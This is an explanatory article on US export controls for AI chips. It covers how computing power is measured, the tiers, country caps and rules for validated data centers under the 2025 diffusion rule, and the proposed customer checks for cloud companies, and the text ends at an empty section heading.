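# Country quotas for AI chips: the US diffusion rule, its successors, and rationing among allies in a supply crisis

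## How AI chips are counted and how US export rules reach them

A country quota for AI chips is a government's limit on how much AI computing power buyers in another country may import. The United States set such quotas in January 2025 through the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and capped imports for most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, never enforced the diffusion rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through a new one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the meantime, US officials had written or drafted other quantity limits, some tied to sales in the United States and some to the size of the buyer.

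Officials designed these limits mainly to keep advanced chips away from China and other rivals. If a war, a blockade or an earthquake stopped the flow of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan, the United States and its allies would have to divide what remained. The export rules would be the most readily available way to do that.

### What an AI chip is and who makes it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip performs many thousands of multiplications at once. Large data centers hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, wired together so they can work on one model.

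Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most buyers want, including the H100, the H200 and the newer GB300. AMD, its American rival, sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. All four companies outsource fabrication to foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC equips its plants with machines from a handful of suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

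A processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Packaging joins these stacks to the processor on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does much of that work, and server makers then build the finished packages into racks. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose controls at more than one step. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory itself.

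### Total processing performance

US rules count AI chips by computing power, because a quota on the number of chips would treat old and new models as equal. The measure they use is total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

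Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. At 16 bits the H100 performs about half as many operations a second, roughly 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 again gives about 15,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The score is a theoretical peak that excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut that lets some chips skip zeros. Nvidia's advertised speeds for the H100 are often twice as high because they include those gains.

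An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one H100, or 15,800 TPP. One threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. For the newest chips, the conversion can overstate the computing power available at 8 bits. The GB300 runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so its official TPP is about 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents, but a user working at 8 bits gets about 2.5.

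TPP determines which chips the rules cover. The US control list's entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with a lot of computing power for their area. BIS put the entry in its present form in October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier test with two simpler paragraphs. The earlier test also included how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections and nearly the same computing power, and BIS dropped that criterion.

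TPP leaves out a good deal, most importantly memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its memory. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each step of output, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads memory about 40% faster, so a quota in TPP would count the two chips equally even though the H200 can serve more users. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly addressed this in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of some sales to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must also report the chip's memory capacity, its peak power consumption and the speed of its connections to other devices. However,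 the rule's limit on export volume counts only TPP.

### Why a chip made in Taiwan for France can need US permission

US export law also applies outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what falls under US jurisdiction: everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Marseille might fit none of these categories, but it is still covered by the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology.

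The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out the rule's two tests for AI chips. One concerns how the chip was made. A chip meets this test if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. It also does so if the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single American machine on the production line can be enough, and every advanced foundry uses such machines.

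The other test is where the chip is going. The 2024 version covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for a buyer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in the group, so the rules list it separately. The test did not cover a French company buying chips for its own use in France. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* then extended the test to chips destined for "any location worldwide". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed most of the diffusion rule but kept this worldwide scope.

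A good can fall under US jurisdiction without needing a license. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the diffusion rule required a license to export or re-export advanced chips or to transfer them within a country. That worldwide requirement is gone, so an ordinary French buyer needs no license today, but the French subsidiary of a Chinese company still does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that the requirement for such subsidiaries applies wherever they are located and has been in force since November 2023. A French-owned data center can also need a license if the seller knows that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau.

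The US government could change this arrangement for an ally quickly. It already claims jurisdiction over the chips that French companies buy from Taiwan, and it could require licenses for them just by adding France to a list. The November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce designate further countries, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, where there is a high risk of diversion, meaning that forbidden buyers would get the chips or the use of them. Restricting exports because of a shortage would probably require a new rule, but BIS can issue one quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it its powers, exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public first.

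### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

A license is the government's permission for a particular export. The seller tells BIS what goods it wants to send, how many, and who will receive them, and BIS decides together with other agencies. A published default usually guides the decision. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to give BIS a reason to make an exception. In a case-by-case review, BIS considers the application without either presumption.

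These defaults affect whether companies apply at all, since few sellers will spend months on an application they expect to lose. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for users in China and Macau, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. Only exports from the United States qualified for case-by-case review, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial.

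A license exception lets anyone who meets its written conditions ship without applying for a license. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which the November 2026 rule left in place, serves companies that need to move controlled items across borders to develop and produce chips. Some exceptions depend on the country as well as the goods. For example, one called STA is open in the United Arab Emirates only to approved entities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which holds the official country groups. BIS can also approve a company in advance as a validated end user, which lets it receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment.

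### Four ways to limit quantity

A license requirement by itself determines only whether a sale may go ahead. Governments have used or proposed four methods to also control the quantity exported.

A fixed ceiling sets the amount in advance, as the diffusion rule did when it capped the total TPP that most countries could import over a set period. A ratio ties exports to domestic sales. Under the January 2026 rule, the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP of that chip sold for use in the United States. A right of first refusal gives home buyers priority without setting an amount. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in the US Congress in 2025, would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to arms-embargoed countries. Under case-by-case licensing, officials set the amount for each application. According to the website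 CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, in August 2026 each application for AI chips required a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it.

The four kinds of rule can produce much the same sales when chips are plentiful, but different sales in a shortage. Suppose a company normally sells 70,000 chips of one model at home and 30,000 to a single foreign country, and its output then falls by half, to 50,000. A fixed ceiling of 30,000 would not constrain the company, which could still export that many or none. A rule limiting exports to half of that year's home sales would allow at most about 16,700 exports, with the other 33,300 chips going to home buyers. If home buyers had first refusal and still wanted 70,000, they could buy the whole output, leaving none for the foreign country. Under case-by-case licensing, exports would depend on what officials chose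 to approve that year, which neither the seller nor the foreign government could work out in advance.

All four methods limit what foreigners may buy without requiring anyone to sell to them. If a country with a ceiling of 30,000 chips receives only 5,000, it has no right to the other 25,000.

An entitlement, or allocation, is a share of scarce supply that a country is due to receive. It requires much more of governments. They need a figure for the total supply, a rule for dividing it, and a party obliged to deliver, which could be a company that its government can order to ship or another country that has agreed to take less. Export licensing provides only part of this. By refusing licenses, BIS can stop chips from going elsewhere, which may leave more for a favored ally. But a license permits a sale without compelling it, so a company licensed to send 10,000 chips to France can still sell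 them in Texas.

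## The 2025 AI diffusion rule: three groups of countries and a cap for most

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule took effect that day, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. BIS then told its enforcement officials not to enforce those requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No exporter ever had to count a shipment against a country's cap, so the evidence for how the caps would have worked comes from the rule's text and BIS's explanations of it.

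### The reasons for the rule

The rule grew out of slow negotiations over chips for the Persian Gulf. In 2023 BIS began to require licenses to export top AI chips to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centers, or building data centers abroad through shell companies. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, described how the Emirati technology company G42 got access to Nvidia chips after months of talks, and only in exchange for divesting from Chinese firms, stripping out its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. The administration was pleased with the result, but it wanted standard terms because it could not repeat the process with every buyer in every country.

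The administration publicly justified the rule mostly on security grounds. In the BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials warned that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. A White House fact sheet added a commercial aim, to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

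It is less obvious how a limit on chips for Portugal or India would serve these ends. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, saw the cap as an admission that the United States could not police every data center. Sending less computing power to the countries it trusted less would leave less to leak to China. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, inferred that officials also wanted to make other countries dependent on American chips and standards before China could export enough chips to offer an alternative. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, listed leverage for deals with other governments among the rule's priorities.

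These are all reasons for the US to limit how many chips some countries get when chips are available to sell, and they provide no basis for dividing a supply that is too small.

### The three tiers

The rule relaxed its worldwide license requirement to different degrees for different countries. Lawyers and officials soon called the resulting groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 other countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Under a new license exception, buyers in Tier 1 could import as many chips as they liked if they signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to anyone outside Tier 1 without permission. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the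 buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

Tier 3 was Macau and the 23 countries under a US arms embargo. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists them all, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe. Little changed for these countries, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for any quantity of chips.

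The remaining countries, about 150 of them, were in Tier 2. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, along with 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27.

A buyer's treatment depended on its parent company's country as well as its own location. A Chinese-owned data center in Germany got Tier 3 terms. A Polish-owned one there could not use the Tier 1 exception either, though BIS would presume in favor of approving its license.

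BIS said it chose the Tier 1 members because their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and had industries likely to use AI in line with US interests. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) quotes this explanation and infers that the allies in Tier 2 were there because their governments had not yet adopted comparable controls on AI chips. Harithas similarly suspected that Washington left Poland and the Baltic states out of Tier 1, though they were among the strongest supporters of US security policy, because it doubted their capacity to enforce export rules or thought chips might be diverted from them.

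That explanation fits poorly with a list that BIS had drawn up six weeks earlier. In December 2024, as Goujon and colleagues note, BIS exempted a group of partner countries from new US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The group included Poland and every other EU member except Cyprus and Malta, but not South Korea. In January, BIS put South Korea in the favored group and left Poland out. The two lists covered different goods, and South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, so BIS may have had good reasons for both. But an ally could not have predicted its place on the second list from its place on the first.

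The tiers also applied to model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned. BIS required a license to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. No model had yet reached that threshold, according to Winter-Levy. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries could hold such weights in Tier 1 or Tier 2 countries if they met security standards, while companies from elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. Published weights were exempt, as were those of any closed model less capable than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule set no country quota for weights, which anyone with a copy can duplicate.

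### The cap on Tier 2 countries

Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP under license from 2025 to 2027, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, which Harithas priced at about $1.25 billion. By his account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP, so the full cap would have allowed about six times the TPP of that cluster.

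The cap was the same for every country it covered, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described as "one across-the-board allocation." Iceland, with about 400,000 people, could have imported one H100-equivalent for every eight inhabitants, and India one for every 29,000. A uniform cap is easy to administer and spares BIS from arguing with 150 governments over each one's allocation, but it is unrelated to need, population or the size of a country's industry.

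Under the regulation, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would add up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025 and ignore earlier exports. A country that already had large data centers therefore got the same new allowance as one that had none. BIS nonetheless described the cap as a limit on a country's "cumulative installed base," which suggests a count of the chips in place.

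The cap mainly limited medium and large purchases by ordinary local buyers. It did not cover small orders, chips that companies imported to build or test products, or data centers belonging to companies that BIS had approved in advance. It also did not cover chips below the control threshold, and Goujon and colleagues give Nvidia's H20 as an example. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but reads memory faster, so a country could have bought any number of chips that were quite good at running models, though poor at training them.

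Until a country reached its cap, BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval. After that, it would apply a "policy of denial," which lawyers interpreted differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) treated it as a flat refusal, while Gibson Dunn and ArentFox Schiff both called it a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome. The stricter reading is more natural, since BIS used "presumption of denial" for China in the same passage. On that reading, once Portugal reached its cap, a Portuguese company would have faced a firmer refusal than a company in Shanghai.

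A government could raise its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. According to the White House, governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States could double their caps to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The regulation provided only that allocations "may be increased up to 100%," and Covington notes that US officials first had to judge a government's commitments appropriate. BIS would then add the country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. Even full cooperation would not have removed the cap, because the rule provided no way for a Tier 2 country to move into Tier 1.

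BIS's public web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, has a "Country Allocation Dashboard" where buyers and governments were to track each country's cap and the TPP that BIS had licensed to it so far. BIS promised to update the dashboard regularly, but the page is still dated January 15, 2025.

### Small orders

A company outside Tier 3 could import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100-equivalents) each calendar year without a license. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

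To use the exception, the seller had to obtain a certificate before shipping that the buyer had not used up its allowance for the year, and it then had 30 days to send BIS a copy. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice. The chips also had to go directly to the buyer, which Covington and Perkins Coie both read as ruling out sales through distributors. That would have been awkward for small customers, who often buy from resellers. A US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, announced a customs filing code for shipments under the exception.

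These orders did not count against the country cap, according to BIS's press release. The exemption protected small buyers, since a laboratory could still get its chips after larger companies had used up the cap. It also made the cap much looser than it looked. Ten unrelated companies, each importing the full 1,700 every year for three years, would have brought in 51,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the cap. BIS gave one allowance to each ultimate parent company so that a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But separate firms could each have used the exception, and one of them could have rented computing power from all the others. Chips spread across ten sites are much less useful for training a large model than the same number in one building, but the difference is small for running finished models.

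### One country under the rule

Suppose that exporters had started applying the rule in Poland, a Tier 2 country, and that BIS had not yet licensed anything to it.

A university orders 1,000 H100s for its computing center. The order totals 15.8 million TPP, which is within the small-order limit. The university signs the certificate, and the seller notifies BIS and ships the chips without a license. Poland's total on the dashboard stays at zero, and the university can buy about 700 more H100s that year on the same terms.

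A Polish data center company then orders 20,000 H100s, or 316 million TPP. BIS has not approved the company in advance, so the seller has to apply for a license. The application includes the purchase order and the total TPP. BIS starts from a presumption of approval, finds no reason to object and grants the license. Poland has now used 40% of its cap and has 474 million TPP left, or 30,000 H100-equivalents.

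The next year the company wants to expand and orders 10,000 GB300s. That is half as many chips as before, but at 60,000 TPP each they total 600 million TPP, 126 million more than Poland has left. The regulation set a presumption of approval "up to" the cap and a policy of denial once the country had met it, but did not specify how to treat an order that would exceed the cap. BIS could have licensed 7,900 of the chips and refused the other 2,100, or refused the whole application. If it had licensed the 7,900, Poland's cap would have been full, and BIS would have denied the next Polish company's application.

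The company would have had a few ways to get the rest. The Polish government could have negotiated an agreement with Washington to double the cap to 1.58 billion TPP. Both orders would then have fitted, with 664 million to spare, but the company would have had to wait for the talks to finish. The company could also have applied for approved status of its own, or rented computing power from an American cloud company that already had that status. Otherwise, it could have bought about 450 GB300s a year as small orders and hoped for a new cap in 2028.

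### A fixed cap buys fewer chips each year

Because the cap is fixed at 790 million TPP, it allows fewer chips as chips get faster. Harithas calculated how many by dividing the cap by the computing power of successive Nvidia models. For 2027 he used an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, which makes a chip 2.07 times as fast after two years. The TPP figures below follow from his results.

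| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the country cap | Chips within one company's yearly small-order limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 50,000 | 1,700 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 21,987 | 742 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 13,192 | 448 |
| Typical 2027 chip (estimate) | about 124,000 | 6,373 | 217 |

A country that filled its cap late, with newer chips, would have had fewer chips than one that filled it early, but the same total processing performance (TPP), the official measure. By this measure, 13,192 GB300s are equivalent to 50,000 H100s, and they need less space and electricity.

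Part of the loss is real, however, for anyone working at 8 bits, where a GB300 performs well below its official score. The whole cap would have allowed such a user about 33,000 H100-equivalents, a third fewer than when the H100 was the current chip.

The larger problem is that everyone else's computing power was growing, and BIS's own figures show that it expected this growth to be fast. The rule gave companies from outside Tier 3 that won approved status a separate allowance in each country where they operated. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these allowances about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. The allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose eightfold to 5,064 million by 2027. The country cap was about 25% larger than one approved company's allowance at the start, but less than a sixth of it by the end.

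The cap was small from the start for some countries. Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data center capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 by 2027, with nearly half of that designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia puts 72 GB300s in a rack that draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so Malaysia's whole cap would have fitted into about 183 racks drawing 24 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity designed for such chips. Malaysia could have filled much of the remainder only with approved companies' chips. Most Tier 2 countries had no plans close to this scale and, as Winter-Levy argued, might never have reached their caps. But the rule didn't let countries transfer unused allowances to one another, so Malaysia couldn't have used its neighbors'.

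Better software has the opposite effect. A week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Goujon and colleagues put the price of using it at about 4% of o1's. If developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, a fixed amount of computing power becomes more useful over time. A hospital that only wants a good model to read scans might not have minded a fixed cap, but a company with American competitors would have, because those competitors could use the same software improvements on far more chips.

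BIS could have changed the number. The rule committed it to an annual review, with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, of the caps for later years. BIS said on its information page that it had set a three-year schedule to give industry predictability, and had set no caps beyond 2027 because security needs and the AI industry were changing. But the same rule included a rising schedule for approved companies and a self-adjusting threshold for model weights. BIS could have done something similar for countries, for instance by setting each cap as a share of the previous year's world production.

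### First come, first served

BIS would have approved applications for each country in the order they arrived until the country's allowance ran out. It set none of the allowance aside for particular users and gave the country's own government no say in who received it. In the Polish example, two orders from a single company used up three years' supply. If the health ministry had then wanted 3,000 chips for a national project, it would have been too late, however strong its case.

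BIS explained that any chips it licensed to a company without approved status would count against the cap of the country hosting them, so foreign buyers would have drawn on the same cap as local ones. An Indian company that built a data center near Warsaw would have used up part of Poland's cap, even if all its customers were in India. The rule was less clear for buyers from Tier 1. If a French company applied to send chips to its Warsaw office after Poland's cap was full, one paragraph gave it a presumption of approval because it was French, but another prescribed a policy of denial because the chips were going to Poland.

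A queue like this rewards companies for applying early and asking for too much. BIS required a purchase order with each application, which would have kept out some speculative claims, but it accepted orders that were contingent on the license. So a buyer could have claimed a large part of its country's cap without committing to pay for any chips. BIS also planned to count TPP when it granted a license, and the rule did not explain how a country would get back TPP that a buyer had licensed but never imported. For approved companies, by contrast, BIS said that lost, broken and resold chips would not count.

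The dashboard would have helped only a little, because it showed the TPP that BIS had already licensed but not the TPP in pending applications. A company that saw 474 million TPP available could not have known whether three competitors had already applied for all of it. That is a serious risk for data center developers, who must pay for land, power and cooling long before the chips arrive. Harithas pointed out that developers finance these projects largely with debt and count on filling them quickly, so even a short delay can leave them with loan payments and no income. He expected many owners in Tier 2 countries to avoid the risk by leasing their buildings to American cloud companies, which could bring in chips under their own authorization.

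## The diffusion rule's limits on cloud companies and data center locations

An American cloud company that leased a building in Malaysia could have applied to BIS to become a validated end user instead of drawing on Malaysia's country cap. BIS limited validated companies mainly by restricting where they could put their computing power.

BIS had opened this kind of approval in October 2024 to data centers that met strict security requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The diffusion rule split the program into universal and national status. Universal status was for companies from Tier 1 countries and covered data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. National status was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Under both, the owner of the chips had to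 apply, and if a different company ran them, that company needed approval too.

Approval alone would not have kept the chips where US officials wanted them. Harithas points out that cloud companies look for places with cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives, and that the United States cannot always rely on the countries that offer these.

### The 75%, 50% and 7% limits

A company with universal status could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any single Tier 2 country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. Companies headquartered in allied countries had no such requirement for their home country or the United States.

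According to AGORA's copy, the regulation measured these shares in total processing performance (TPP) and counted all the controlled chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips that a cloud company rented from another approved owner would have counted toward that owner's limits instead.

Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but under the diffusion rule a company could use its full allowance abroad only if it also owned enough chips at home. The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent for this requirement in US export rules and compared it to the Commerce Department's efforts to bring chip manufacturing to the United States.

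Within these limits, a universal company had a good deal of freedom. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and promised to attach no conditions beyond those in the rule. But the company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could require a license for such a move.

### A company with one million H100-equivalents

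A US cloud company that owned one million H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, could place at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia, 40% more than Malaysia's entire country cap.

The company could place up to 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries. It would need at least four countries to reach that total, for example 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and Brazil and 40,000 in Poland. At least 500,000 would have to be in the United States, and the other 250,000 could be there or in any other Tier 1 country.

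If the company then wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, it would have to expand to about 1.43 million worldwide. For each one it added in Malaysia, it would have to add about 13 elsewhere, at least seven of them in the United States.

Unlike a fixed cap, a ratio like this does not go out of date, because the allowance grows with the company. But it gives small companies a very small allowance, as the following figures in H100-equivalents show.

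| Company's worldwide total | Most in one Tier 2 country | Most in all Tier 2 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,500 | 12,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 350,000 | 1,250,000 |

The smallest company in the table could install about 13 racks of GB300s in Malaysia, hardly enough to justify a data center of its own. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the 7% share would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips." Only the largest companies could place that many in a single country, since a company needed nearly 2.9 million H100-equivalents worldwide to place 200,000 in one Tier 2 country.

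Even the largest companies might not have been able to carry out Malaysia's plans. The capacity projected there by 2027 for Nvidia's most advanced chips would have held GB300s equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s. If each universal company placed 7% of its worldwide computing power in Malaysia, together they would have needed about 51 million H100-equivalents worldwide to fill that capacity.

### National status

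National status gave each approved company its own allowance in each country. Goujon and colleagues mention G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Singtel in Singapore as companies that could have applied.

The allowances are ceilings on a company's total installed base, measured in H100-equivalents. In the regulation's table, the ceiling starts at 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025, rises by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, and then rises by 50,000 a quarter to 270,000 at the end of that year. It is 320,000 throughout 2027. The figures usually reported for 2025, 2026 and 2027 (100,000, 270,000 and 320,000) are the year-end ceilings. A company that had 270,000 in place at the end of 2026 could therefore add only 50,000 the next year.

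The rule did not limit how many companies BIS could approve in one country. Three Polish companies with full allowances could have owned 960,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, compared with 50,000 under Poland's country cap. So the computing power a Tier 2 country could own depended much more on how many of its companies BIS approved than on the cap.

BIS had wide discretion over these approvals and could add conditions for riskier locations, which it had promised not to do for universal companies. The regulation was inconsistent about the host government's role. One passage allowed BIS to seek assurances from that government before approving a company, while another made companies from Tier 2 countries eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. On the stricter reading, no Polish company could have qualified until Poland had such an arrangement.

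### The security conditions

Both kinds of company had to meet many conditions. Their data centers had to satisfy FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

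A company also had to show that it did not depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from China or other Tier 3 countries, and it had to report most investments from them. It had to vet anyone with unescorted access to a data center and exclude people who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service. If it stored the weights of a controlled model, it had to keep them on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief could not copy the weights quickly. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the standards for buildings, cybersecurity and staff.

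Each company had to send BIS a count of its chips by facility twice a year. National companies also had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. The regulation suggested doing this by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chips are close to the server.

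Every approved company also needed procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips." The regulation did not specify who might seize them, but host governments were an obvious possibility, so the condition would have been awkward for them.

### Renting to foreign customers

BIS also hoped to close what Gibson Dunn called a loophole, the renting of chips abroad by Chinese companies that could not import them.

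Under the diffusion rule, a validated company could not, without permission from BIS, train a closed model above the 10^26-operation threshold for a customer headquartered outside Tier 1. It could not train such a model in a Tier 2 country for anyone, including itself. It could adapt an existing model to a new purpose there if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. Buyers in Tier 1 who used the license exception for their countries had to promise not to rent out their chips to train such models for customers from outside Tier 1.

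Cloud companies could still rent out chips for running models. Under the regulation, BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States. A Chinese bank could therefore have rented chips in Malaysia to run a customer service model, although cloud companies had to refuse Chinese military and intelligence agencies. The White House presented this as intentional, saying the rule still permitted general-purpose uses "from telecommunications to banking."

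The rule could also affect training inside the United States. In an alert republished on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown considered a cloud company that rents American chips to the US subsidiary of a company from outside Tier 1, which uses them to train a controlled model. The cloud company might break the rules by giving the subsidiary the finished weights, even if they never left the country. At a minimum, it had to ask where the subsidiary meant to send them.

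### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

These limits could work only if cloud companies knew who their customers were. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a general requirement that they find out. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023. Because the 2021 order responded to foreign cyberattacks and predated the AI chip controls, the proposal dealt mostly with criminals and hackers who rent American servers.

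The draft rule in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's identity before opening an account. They would have collected the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, so that a Chinese company could not simply rent computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. The law firm Blank Rome compared these checks to the ones banks make.

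Foreign resellers would have had to make the same identity checks. If a US cloud company knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Commerce Department could have restricted or barred access for particular foreign customers or countries. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A company with an approved program to prevent abuse could have been exempted from the identity checks, but would still have had to report these customers.

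If the department had adopted the proposal, BIS would have had much better information for enforcing the diffusion rule's training limits. But the checks applied only to American cloud companies and the resellers of their services, so they would not have covered a Malaysian company that owned its chips and rented them directly to Chinese customers. AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025.

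US officials later attached similar duties to chip sales. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule on sales to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. In November 2026, BIS (2026) applied a separate license rule to remote access through data centers in third countries.

### Owning or renting

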